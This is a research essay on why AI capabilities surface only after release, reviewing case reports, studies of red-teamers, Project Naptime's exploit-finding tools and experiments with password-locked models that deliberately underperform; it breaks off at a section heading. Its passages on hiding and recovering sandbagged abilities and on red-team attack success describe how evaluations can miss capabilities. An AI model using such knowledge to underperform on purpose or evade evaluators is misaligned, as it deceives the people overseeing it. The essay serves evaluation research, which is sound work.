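In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that one of Google's AI programs had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that the AI could translate Bengali after a small amount of prompting in it.

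Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, noted that Google's paper on PaLM, apparently the model in question, listed Bengali among the languages in its training data. The share was small, but the data ran to hundreds of billions of words, so it still included a great deal of Bengali. Manyika's observation may have been accurate, since a model can need very little prompting to show what it has already learned. The mistake was to assume that the model had gained the ability without training on Bengali, when testers just hadn't drawn it out before.

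The claim that language models had taught themselves chemistry spread a few weeks earlier. In a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that the models had done this silently, to a research-grade level, and that researchers noticed only later. Senator Chris Murphy then wrote that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. AI researchers objected that these models learn from text that includes a lot of chemistry, and did not decide to study it.

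Language models can help with some chemistry, but no published test seems to establish both that the ability was research-grade and that nobody had noticed it. OpenAI gave the chemist Andrew White access to GPT-4 months before its release so that he could look for dangerous uses in his field, which means that at least one developer had thought of chemistry early.

Both stories closely resemble the true ones, so any new report is worth checking in the same way. It needs evidence that the model can do the task and that it could already do it when testers looked. A claim that nobody expected the ability needs separate evidence, such as a list of what the developer tested. The chess story would fail this last check, because OpenAI had apparently trained for chess and tested for it.

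### Which step failed

The table gives the most likely reason each ability was found late. These reasons are judgements based on public records, and a developer's internal notes could show that several are wrong.

| Ability | Model and release | Earlier testing | Who found it, and when | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3, mid-2020 | OpenAI tested arithmetic without written steps | AI Dungeon players and other users, July 2020 | Under-elicitation; the prompt was new, not the use |
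| Chess | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | Outsiders tested GPT-4 in chat form; OpenAI apparently had its own results | Slatton, on the day of release | Under-elicitation, partly because of chat training |
| Naming authors | GPT-4, March 2023; Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | OpenAI considered identification with outside data; Piper tested successive models | janus, by 2024; Piper, April 2026 | At first not thought of or not tried; later, mostly not yet there |
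| Protein complexes | AlphaFold2, July 2021 | DeepMind concentrated on single chains | Moriwaki, within days | Under-elicitation; the input format was new |
| Photo geolocation | o3, April 2025 | OpenAI tested an earlier model in 2023 | GeoGuessr players, within weeks | Not yet there in earlier models |
| Untrained visual tasks | Veo 3, May 2025 | Unclear | Wiedemer and colleagues, by September 2025 | Not thought of, or not yet there in earlier models |

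None of the six discoveries is a clear case of a use nobody had thought of. Author identification and the visual tasks are possible cases, but for both, a later model was also much better than an earlier one. Except for geolocation, the other discoveries are best explained by under-elicitation.

Imagination still mattered, because in the arithmetic, chess and protein cases people hadn't thought of the right way to ask. But none of the case reports can show that fixation was the cause, because inexperience with a new kind of system would look much the same.

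The cases include no clear example of a team considering a use and rejecting it as implausible, probably because such decisions rarely leave a public record. They also include no example of sandbagging, which a user's anecdote would be a poor way to detect.

### What case reports can't tell us

People remember these six cases because the discoveries were surprising. An ability found before release gets little attention, since the developer gives it a line in a safety report or trains the model to refuse requests to use it. Nobody seems to count the abilities that testers found in time. The six late discoveries could be the only failures among hundreds of successes, or a small part of what testers missed.

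Suppose a model has 200 abilities worth knowing about. In one case, testers find 190 before release and users find the other ten. In another, testers find 20, users find ten and 170 remain unknown. The public would hear about the same ten discoveries in both cases, even though testers found 95% of the abilities in the first and 10% in the second.

The sample is also biased in two opposite directions. It overrepresents uses that nobody expected, because surprises make good stories. But it can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet, and those matter most here. There is no obvious way to tell which bias is larger.

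Users found the chess ability in a day and the protein trick within a week. These short delays may exaggerate how quickly the public finds what testers miss, because quick discoveries are the easiest to connect with a release. If an old model has an ability that nobody has noticed by 2028, newer models will probably do the same thing better by then, and few people will bother to check the old one.

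"After release" refers to when the public learned of an ability. OpenAI seems to have known about GPT-4's chess ability, and DeepMind was probably working on protein complexes before users wrote about them. Counting either as an oversight by the developer would exaggerate the problem.

The largest difference between these examples and the work of dangerous-capability evaluators is the subject matter. A team testing whether a model can help with weapons or hacking has no reason to test whether it can play chess, so not reporting that ability is little evidence of how well the team does its job. Author identification and geolocation are more relevant because a stalker or a repressive government could use them, but there is no public evidence that a team responsible for assessing such harms looked for either ability and missed it.

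Developers could make future cases much more informative by publishing dated lists of the abilities they tested for, including those they didn't find. When someone discovers a new ability, researchers could check the list and then run the new prompt on older models, as Desai and colleagues did with their 72. If an old model succeeds, its testers missed the ability, and the list would show whether they had tested for it. This works only if developers keep their old models available.

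## Studies of people and programs that test AI models

Case reports usually start from a discovery, so they contain little evidence about how testers choose what to try. A few researchers have instead watched people look for faults in AI systems, or changed one condition at a time and counted the results. Most participants were looking for wrong or offensive answers rather than dangerous abilities, and someone had usually told them what sort of fault to look for. Their task was still closer to an evaluator's work than the tasks in experiments with candles or coffee cups.

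### A map of things to test

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, built a tool called Weaver to help people decide what to test. The tester types in a topic, such as "online toxicity". A language model then lists things related to it in 25 ways, including its types, its motives and how people do it, and repeats this for the items on the list. The resulting map is too large to read, so Weaver starts by showing about ten concepts. It looks for the set that gives the highest value of

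(total distance between the concepts) + α × (total relevance to the topic)

Distance here means difference in meaning, and α is a positive number that sets how much relevance counts. The first term favours variety, and the second keeps out concepts barely related to the topic.

Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could tell a writer's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each student spent 30 minutes on each topic and had the map for only one of them, and the researchers balanced the order. A language model suggested individual test questions in both sessions, so only the map differed.

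With the map, students named 57.6% more concepts worth testing. Yang and colleagues also grouped similar concepts into clusters, so that rising sea levels and warmer seas would fall in one cluster and waste management in another. Students with the map covered 47.7% more clusters. Without it, they spent a growing share of the session refining ideas they already had. This looks like fixation, though students who had run out of ideas would behave the same way.

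Students with the map gained partly because they could pick concepts from the screen, while students without it had to think of their own. The extra concepts are no less useful to an evaluator, but the experiment doesn't show that the map helped students think of more concepts themselves.

The map also narrowed some choices. Students who had it explored violence much more often, but they rarely explored science and engineering, which students without the map did think of. Yang and colleagues suggest that the map's examples may have anchored these students too heavily. This resembles design fixation, except that here the examples increased the overall range of ideas.

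Students found about 11 wrong answers with or without the map, so covering more concepts didn't lead to more faults within the session. Yang and colleagues expect the map to help in longer sessions, once people without it run out of concepts, but they didn't test this.

The bigger problem for finding unconceived uses, which the alternative-uses test shares, is that the clusters came only from concepts that at least one of the 20 students had named or selected. Weaver's formula may also work against unusual ideas. It rates a concept as relevant if a language model assigns it a high probability of coming up alongside the topic, and people have seldom written about a use that hardly anyone has thought of. A map like this probably helps a team recall known risks more than find new ones.

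Weaver's users also have to choose the topic. One user, a software developer building a tool to explain code, at first got only generic suggestions. The suggestions became useful when the developer entered a much narrower topic, the difficulties that novice programmers have with code for charts. An evaluator who entered "dangers of chatbots" might also get generic suggestions.

### Suggestions from a machine

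In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 11 people who evaluate and red-team generative AI in industry. Their tool rewrites a test prompt from the viewpoint of a character the tester has described, and then suggests further changes. All 11 were surprised by what it did with their characters, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Several said the suggestions, even ones they didn't follow, were most useful for getting them out of a repetitive pattern.

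These reports come from a small group. Everyone worked by hand for ten minutes, then used a fixed list of risks and styles, then used the characters for half an hour, so they had more practice by the last session. Deng and colleagues ask for a larger experiment that varies the order. The researchers also supplied the starting prompts, each of which already named a harm, so the testers were finding new ways to request a given harm rather than identifying new harms.

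Deng and colleagues also ran a fully automated version. Characters based on ordinary users produced the most varied prompts. Characters based on expert red-teamers were better at getting harmful answers, and one of them raised the success rate by 68%. A team that chose its method by success rate alone could therefore end up with less varied tests.

Giving testers a character to play might also narrow what each of them thinks of. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this by having each person or model produce ten ideas and tracking how quickly new categories accumulate. Slow accumulation indicates fixation, meaning that later ideas mostly fall into the same categories as earlier ones. Personas made language models differ more from one another but made each one more fixated. If human testers respond similarly, a team would need many different characters,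 because each tester would think of fewer kinds of ideas.

### What testers already know

Testers may miss something because they don't know enough about the people it affects. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom a common stereotype portrays as inferior. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express that stereotype. Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful.

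Many of the participants' ideas for tests came from their own lives. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in some areas wanted tutors only from prestigious universities and built a test around that preference. Even a flexible thinker couldn't have thought of this test without having heard of the preference.

The participants varied their methods less than their situations. The researchers had given them templates for six strategies, and most people kept these open as they worked. One strategy, role-play, featured in 37 of the 82 attempts. One person used it in five out of eight, changing the role each time. It succeeded about 70% of the time, so reusing it was reasonable, but a team that wants to try a wide range of methods would need to notice when testers keep returning to the same one.

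The participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such searching questions. They may be right, but Kim and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no comparison group of people from outside the stereotyped group. The participants' distress also rose sharply during the task, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. An AI company that recruits people for their painful experiences has to weigh this distress against the extra coverage.

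Professional training also affects what people test. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts, all with a background in computer science. Twenty described the work as searching a huge space of possible prompts for ones that succeed. The other two, who came from language processing, described it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or contradictions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who is using a model, in what setting, and how harm can build up over a long exchange.

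That could be fixation on the methods of one's own field, but the interviewees also gave more deliberate reasons. One researcher disliked work on rewriting prompts because it seemed to contribute little technically. Another tested for what the European Union's AI Act requires. Two became interested after seeing users share conversations that got around a chatbot's safeguards. People can leave a use untested, even one they have thought of, because their field doesn't reward the work or the law doesn't require it.

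Most of the 22 participants were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. The researchers also left out projects on security exploits and code generation. The results may therefore not apply to teams that test for dangerous capabilities. Those teams often include specialists from other fields.

### Changing only the instructions

Red-teamers rarely choose all their own targets. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) leaves the scope and threat models to the organisers, although outside experts can broaden them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these decisions matter.

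Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied in 13 respects, including length, the range of risks, whether they gave examples, and whether they defined harm. Some only told people to make the AI behave badly, while others included a detailed classification of risks. Two teams testing the same model for the same kind of harm might therefore have received almost completely different instructions.

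They then ran a simulation in which a language model played the red-teamer. They took instructions from five real exercises, including one by AISI and one by KAIST, Kim and colleagues' university. They rewrote each set of instructions in nine versions, each naming one of three risk areas (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. For each of the resulting 45 sets, the red-teaming model wrote 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five models, including the red-teaming model itself, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

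The risk area in the instructions affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model under test. The researchers' statistical model works with the logarithm of the odds that an attack succeeds. Results for different risk areas varied around the average with a standard deviation of 0.214, and results for different target models with one of 0.273. A typical shift therefore multiplies the odds by

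- e^0.214 = 1.24 for the risk area
- e^0.273 = 1.31 for the model under test

If 17% of attacks succeed on average, a shift of the first size would raise that to about 20%, and the second to about 21%. Neither change is large, and both estimates are rough because they come from only three risk areas and five models. A different choice of models could easily have widened or reversed the gap between the two estimates. Still, anyone comparing two models' red-teaming results needs to know whether the teams had the same instructions.

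Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm (21.7%, versus 14.4% without them) and less often when they included an explicit definition of harm (15.1%, versus 18.7% without one). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example provides a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger a model's tendency to refuse.

The number of attacks makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The researchers assigned the risk areas, but whether there were examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they started from, so the comparison is between a few texts that also differ in other ways. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a more advanced model as the attacker, though it rewrote the same five texts.

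The success rate of attacks also doesn't measure their breadth. A program that sends 100 slightly reworded copies of one prompt that works scores 100%, while a program that tries 100 different kinds of harm and succeeds with 20 scores only 20%, even though it reveals far more about the model. The examples in these instructions could have narrowed the attacks while making them more successful, which is roughly what Sio and colleagues' meta-analysis found for designers. Feffer and colleagues didn't measure whether that happened.

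Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't be used to certify the absence of harms its instructions never mentioned. That seems right, but the simulation isn't evidence for it, because it didn't count harms outside the named area. The simulation also had no human participants. A language model's output can change with small differences in wording, while a person might ignore the list of risks and follow a hunch, or might stick to the list more closely than a model does. They present their simulations as a reason to study people, not as a substitute for doing so.

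### Paying people to find surprises

Organisers can also influence testers by what they pay for. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game in which people on a crowdworking site earned money by finding web pages that a program had misclassified. One program detected hate speech and another adult content. Companies used such programs to keep advertisements off offensive pages, and might never learn about a page that the program had wrongly passed as harmless.

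The usual way to find errors was to check a sample of the program's decisions, with extra checks where it was unsure. This method is poor at finding pages that the program confidently gets wrong. The game paid up to 50 cents a page, with higher payments when the program had been more confident.

| | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among pages submitted in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
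| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

In a quarter of the errors from the game, the program had classified an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence. The two methods also found different kinds of error. A new program trained on the errors from one method did poorly on the errors from the other.

The percentages aren't quite comparable because players saw the program's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could discard failures that a random sample would have included. The difference in the kinds of error is better evidence that the game tested things the usual checks didn't.

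The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In an early version, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find. The researchers had to split the task in two and pay specifically for the more serious errors, where the program had missed actual hate speech. Evaluators who are paid or praised for each successful attack may similarly keep repeating the easiest ones.

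Later projects have used the same idea. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes giving workers a simple rule that approximates how a program makes its confident decisions, and challenging them to come up with a case that contradicts it. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 to find photographs that image-recognition models got wrong.

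An AI company could adapt the payment rule to test for capabilities. Before testing, its staff would estimate how likely the model was to manage various tasks, and testers would earn the most for demonstrating something the staff had thought unlikely. If a tester demonstrated a use missing from the staff's list, a judge would decide how surprising it was. The analogy has limits because the players in the original game already knew they were looking for hate speech, and a web page is easier to judge than a potentially dangerous ability.

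### Bias in skilled attackers

GAMBiT, a project on human hackers funded by the US intelligence community, provides the best evidence on whether professionals share the habits of mind that psychologists find in students. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which skilled participants each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated company network. In two of the three rounds, the researchers tried to exploit particular biases by planting decoys, such as accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights, or files that encouraged people to persist with a dead end.

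Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* that, among 61 participants, those in the round without decoys got further into the network, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495). They also directed 67.8% of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 49.5% in the second round with decoys (p = 0.003).

The decoys clearly wasted people's time, but it's less clear that they did so by exploiting bias. A rational attacker would also spend some time checking a false lead, and the researchers had no comparison group facing equally distracting decoys that weren't designed to exploit bias. Several decoys had no clear effect when the researchers analyzed them separately. The rounds also took place months apart.

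Related work makes it more plausible that experts have these biases. Beltz and colleagues describe another dataset, for which researchers gave 111 cybersecurity experts standard psychological tasks built into realistic security problems. The researchers found 81% of the biases they looked for.

GAMBiT did not target functional fixedness. The closest bias it targeted was persisting with a failing approach, but the hackers could see that they weren't making progress, unlike an evaluator who has overlooked a use. The project gives some reason to doubt that expertise protects people from biased judgement, but little evidence about whether experts overlook uses.

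### What nobody has measured

In these studies, somebody had already named the goal or the kind of fault, whether a stereotype, a misjudged web page or a file to steal. Participants could choose their method and sometimes the subtopic, as in Weaver. No participant had to work out from scratch what harm a general-purpose model might do.

The researchers also didn't know how much there was to find, except in GAMBiT, whose designers had built the network and knew the route through it. In the other studies, researchers could count what testers found but not what everyone missed. We therefore know that a map or a payment rule can change what testers look at, but not what share of a model's harmful uses testers normally think of.

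### Planting an ability

Researchers could fill part of this gap by training a model to do something that isn't on any standard list of risks and then seeing who thinks to test for it. No study of this kind seems to exist yet.

Suppose researchers train a model to work out from a home's electricity readings when the occupants are away. A burglar could use that ability, but most people wouldn't expect a chatbot to have it. The researchers would first check that the original model does this badly and that the trained one does it well when asked in ordinary words. Otherwise, a team testing the model might miss the ability because of poor elicitation. The researchers would prepare several such abilities and train each model to have a random selection of them, so that no result depended on one lucky guess. Results from teams whose model lacked an ability would show how often people report it by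 mistake.

Half the teams would then practise a method for breaking fixation. Chrysikou's exercise of making up alternative categories is a good candidate. The other half would spend the same time on an exercise that shouldn't affect fixation, such as summarising an old evaluation. Some teams in each half would also get a standard list of risks, to test whether such lists narrow people's ideas. All the teams would have the same time, tools and library of data, and the researchers wouldn't tell them until afterwards that they had planted anything.

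Before touching the model, the teams would write down every use they thought of. They would then choose which to test and run the tests. From these records, the researchers could separately estimate how likely a team is to think of a planted ability, to test for it once they have thought of it, and to draw it out once they test for it. They could also plot how quickly each team's list reached new categories, to see whether the practice delayed when people began repeating themselves.

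Afterwards, each team that had missed an ability would get a small hint, such as to think about household data. If the team then found the ability, it probably had the knowledge but hadn't connected it with the model. If not, working with an expert may have helped the team more than doing an exercise.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that teams normally think of a planted ability 20% of the time and that the method raises this to 40%. With one ability per team, the researchers would need about 82 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting m abilities in each model reduces the number to

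82 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

where ρ is how strongly a team's success on one ability goes with its success on another. With three abilities and a ρ of 0.3, that comes to about 44 teams in each half. Researchers might begin with individual security professionals and graduate students, since professional evaluation teams are scarce and busy.

Even a large experiment couldn't include a use that nobody has imagined, because the researchers have to think of an ability before they can plant it. The share of planted abilities that teams found would also depend on how obscure the researchers had made them, so it couldn't be used to estimate what evaluators miss in real models. Comparing the two halves would be more informative. If practice in breaking fixation didn't change what experienced evaluators thought of, that would be a good reason to spend the time recruiting people with different knowledge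 instead.

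## Experiments on drawing out abilities that models already have

Researchers have already hidden abilities in models, but they did so to test whether elicitation could draw them out, not whether evaluators would think to look for them. Evaluators may miss abilities because nobody thought of the use, and the main competing explanation is poor elicitation.

### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included finding and exploiting bugs in short programs. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on problems involving buffer overflows, where a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold.

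Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would break it. It couldn't write out any reasoning, run the program or revise an input that almost worked. Glazunov and Brand built Project Naptime, a system that gave models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether the attack had worked.

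| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Project Zero | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More attempts alone achieved little. Every success with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.5 regardless of the number of attempts.

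Naptime's tools helped less in other tests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 in twenty attempts without them and 0.21 with them. On a harder set of memory problems, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but part of that gain came from a better crash detector and from an unintended shortcut in some of the problems. After Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut and used the better detector throughout, Naptime raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32 in a single attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 in twenty attempts.

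Some of the failures occurred because Meta hadn't said in the prompt that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's twenty-attempt score on the buffer overflow tests with Naptime rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Meta had already named the danger and written a test for it, so nobody had to think of a new use for GPT-4 Turbo. The model still looked almost incapable on that test. Developers now routinely give models such tools, so this problem is in the past. By November 2024, Naptime's successor had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program (Willison, 2024).

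### Skills behind a password

Naptime raised a score, but on most tasks a higher score doesn't tell evaluators how much ability is still hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding the abilities themselves. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the skill without using the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could tell how much of the skill they had recovered:

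share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Fine-tuning the locked model on good examples recovered most of the hidden skill. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the skill, however many the researchers used.

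They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This needs a way to check answers but no examples. It often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer for training to strengthen, as happened in mathematics.

Later results conflict. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report that fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on eleven locked models. The figure can exceed 100% because a retrained model sometimes does slightly better than it did with the password. But Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, had much less success with two locked versions of the Mistral model.

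| Method | Accuracy, base version | Accuracy, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 39% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% |

These figures are plain accuracies, not shares of a gap, so they can't be compared directly with Le and colleagues' figures. The fine-tuning results also varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers seem to have trained on only a few general-knowledge questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. On a base model with an extra layer of defence, the order reversed, with fine-tuning the whole model reaching 58% and five worked examples only 27%. An evaluator who relied on either method alone could have wrongly concluded that one of these models lacked an ability.

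It's unclear how far these results apply to abilities that nobody hid on purpose. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had often trained the model in the skill before locking it, which may have made the skill easier to recover. Small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also say their models are poorly suited to testing prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts. They used artificial locks because researchers know of only a few natural cases.

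### Blue circles and women in hats

An experiment with image generators comes closer to a natural case, since nobody set out to hide anything. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training pictures.

In some runs, ordinary prompts began to produce small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and in others they never did. But after about 6,000 steps, the researchers could get small blue circles from every run, either by adjusting the model's internal representation of colour or by prompting for an exaggerated blue. So for roughly 2,000 steps, and in some runs until training ended, the models could draw the circle but didn't when prompted normally.

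Park and colleagues found a longer delay with photographs of celebrities. The training pictures included no women in hats, and after two million training steps, ordinary prompts still hadn't produced pictures of them. Adjusting the model's internal state did.

Most of this evidence comes from toy images, and Park and colleagues say further work is needed to see how it applies to real data. Small language models offer a partial parallel. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on all eight tasks, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the models before they could produce it. But a model may not be able to use the information that a classifier can read from it.

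Park and colleagues knew to look for a small blue circle because they had left that combination out of the training data. With a general-purpose model, evaluators would have to decide which of countless combinations to attempt a second time.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

If a model fails a test but passes after fine-tuning, evaluators still don't know whether it had the ability all along. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical if you compare only the model's behavior before training.

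The amount of training needed to produce an ability can suggest whether the model already had it. According to *Bits That Count*, a single example can be enough to draw out an existing ability, while teaching a new one to a similar standard takes orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures how much of the model is changed. Training just 10 to 100 of a language model's millions or billions of adjustable numbers, chosen at random, closed up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one.

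Developers should probably count an ability as present in their risk assessments if it takes little to bring out, especially if anyone can download the model and train it further. The same goes for abilities that developers have tried to remove, because Che, Casper and colleagues could easily undo such removals with a little fine-tuning (*Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*).

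### Why more training doesn't reveal an unconceived use

Evaluators have to choose a task before they can fine-tune a model on it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the method as training a model to perform "the particular dangerous task of interest". The previous section imagined a model that can tell from electricity readings when a home is empty. To draw out this ability by fine-tuning, evaluators would need readings from many homes and a record of when the occupants were away, which nobody would collect without first having thought of this use.

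There are ways to relax this requirement. The examples may not need human-written answers, since *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching or beating human supervision without them. They may not need to come from the same task either. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked several subjects, training on one often unlocked the others. Le and colleagues found that an adjustment fitted on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. So perhaps evaluators could unlock an ability they had never thought of by training the model on something else. (This has limits. Training on a subject that wasn't part of the lock didn't help much.)

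But better elicitation mainly helps evaluators measure the abilities they already test for, though it might occasionally lead them to test for a new one by accident. Even if a perfect method made a model do its best at everything, evaluators wouldn't know that it was excellent at working out from electricity readings when homes are empty, because nobody would have shown it any readings.

### Is the elicitation gap shrinking?

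Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Some researchers think this has narrowed the gap between what models can do and what testers see, because developers have already done much of the elicitation before testing begins.

Several experiments support the idea that this training mostly draws out existing abilities. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

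1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 tries before any reinforcement learning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a better way of choosing among a base model's possible outputs matched reinforcement learning on a single try, without further training.

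In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of a base model, Olmo-3-7B, on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78% just by making it begin every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%, and that training had made the model much more likely to use such an opening. "Okay" seems to work because it begins most of the worked-out reasoning in part of the training data. When they replaced the word with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting with "Chicken" worked too.

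Few testers would think of prompting a model with "Okay", let alone "Chicken". Wang and colleagues instead had a program list the openings the model was already likely to use, then picked the one that led to the most consistent answers. This required 30 mathematics problems but no solutions. A search like this can spare testers from having to think of how to ask, but someone must first choose what to ask about.

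*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities, rather than only drawing out abilities it already has, if a teacher first helps with a few problems that are slightly too hard. A tester who looked for an ability before such training and didn't find it may have been right that the model lacked it.

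Coding results also suggest a narrower gap. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. By 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a deliberately minimal set of tools was enough to reach about 74% on the same benchmark. In another system it describes, individual additions such as long-term memory each added only about two to six percentage points. The models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but elaborate tools seem to matter less for this kind of task than they did.

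The usual reply is that most work is messier than a coding benchmark. Nobody can automatically check whether a model has run a business well for a month, so developers have trained less on such tasks and built fewer good tools for them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that researchers still don't know how much the choice of tools affects scores on general-assistant tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that mistakes in using tools account for more than half of the failures in many agent evaluations. Some of those failures may come from awkward tools rather than a lack of ability.

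People who think the gap has narrowed reasonably reply that evaluators can assume a model would do as well on messy tasks as on the ones it trained for. That gives a cautious estimate for a messy task that somebody has named, such as running a long fraud. The estimate also depends on the model doing its best on the trained tasks, and a model may underperform on purpose.

The gap has probably narrowed for abilities with a checkable result, such as breaking into a network. There is much less reason to think it has narrowed for persuasion or fraud, where success is slow and hard to score.

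### How much does poor elicitation explain?

The formula from the first section was

P(found) = P(conceived) × P(tried if conceived) × P(drawn out if tried)

In all of these experiments, someone had already thought of the use and decided to test it, so the first two terms were 1 and the results are only about the last term. They show that it can be very low, as it was for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, and that tools or a few examples can sometimes raise it close to 1. They don't provide a typical value for professional evaluators, who can't check their results against a password.

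Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 harmful abilities. Its evaluators think of 90 of the uses and test 72 of them. The table shows what they miss if they draw out 30% or 90% of the abilities they test for.

| Reason for missing the ability | 30% drawn out | 90% drawn out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the use | 10 | 10 |
| Someone thought of it, but nobody tested it | 18 | 18 |
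| Evaluators tested it but didn't draw it out | 50 | 7 |
| Total missed | 78 | 35 |

Poor elicitation accounts for 64% of the misses in the first case and 20% in the second. As elicitation improves, uses the evaluators didn't think of account for a growing share of the remaining misses, from 13% to 28% here, even though the evaluators are no worse at imagining uses.

If the evaluators had thought of only 40 of the uses and tested 32 of them, poor elicitation would explain just a quarter of the misses, even at the 30% rate. That share depends heavily on P(conceived), the probability that evaluators think of a use, and none of these experiments measured it.

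Poor elicitation probably explains most documented misses. It was the most likely reason in three of the six cases of abilities found after release, and Naptime is a fourth example. But researchers can only document poor elicitation once someone has thought of the use, so these cases provide little evidence about how common uses nobody has thought of are.

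## What published evaluations and safety rules tell testers to look for

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they watch for, and system cards, which describe how they tested particular models. These documents are the best public evidence of which uses dangerous-capability teams have thought to test. They are incomplete because companies don't publish every test they run or every idea they reject.

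### The areas that companies track

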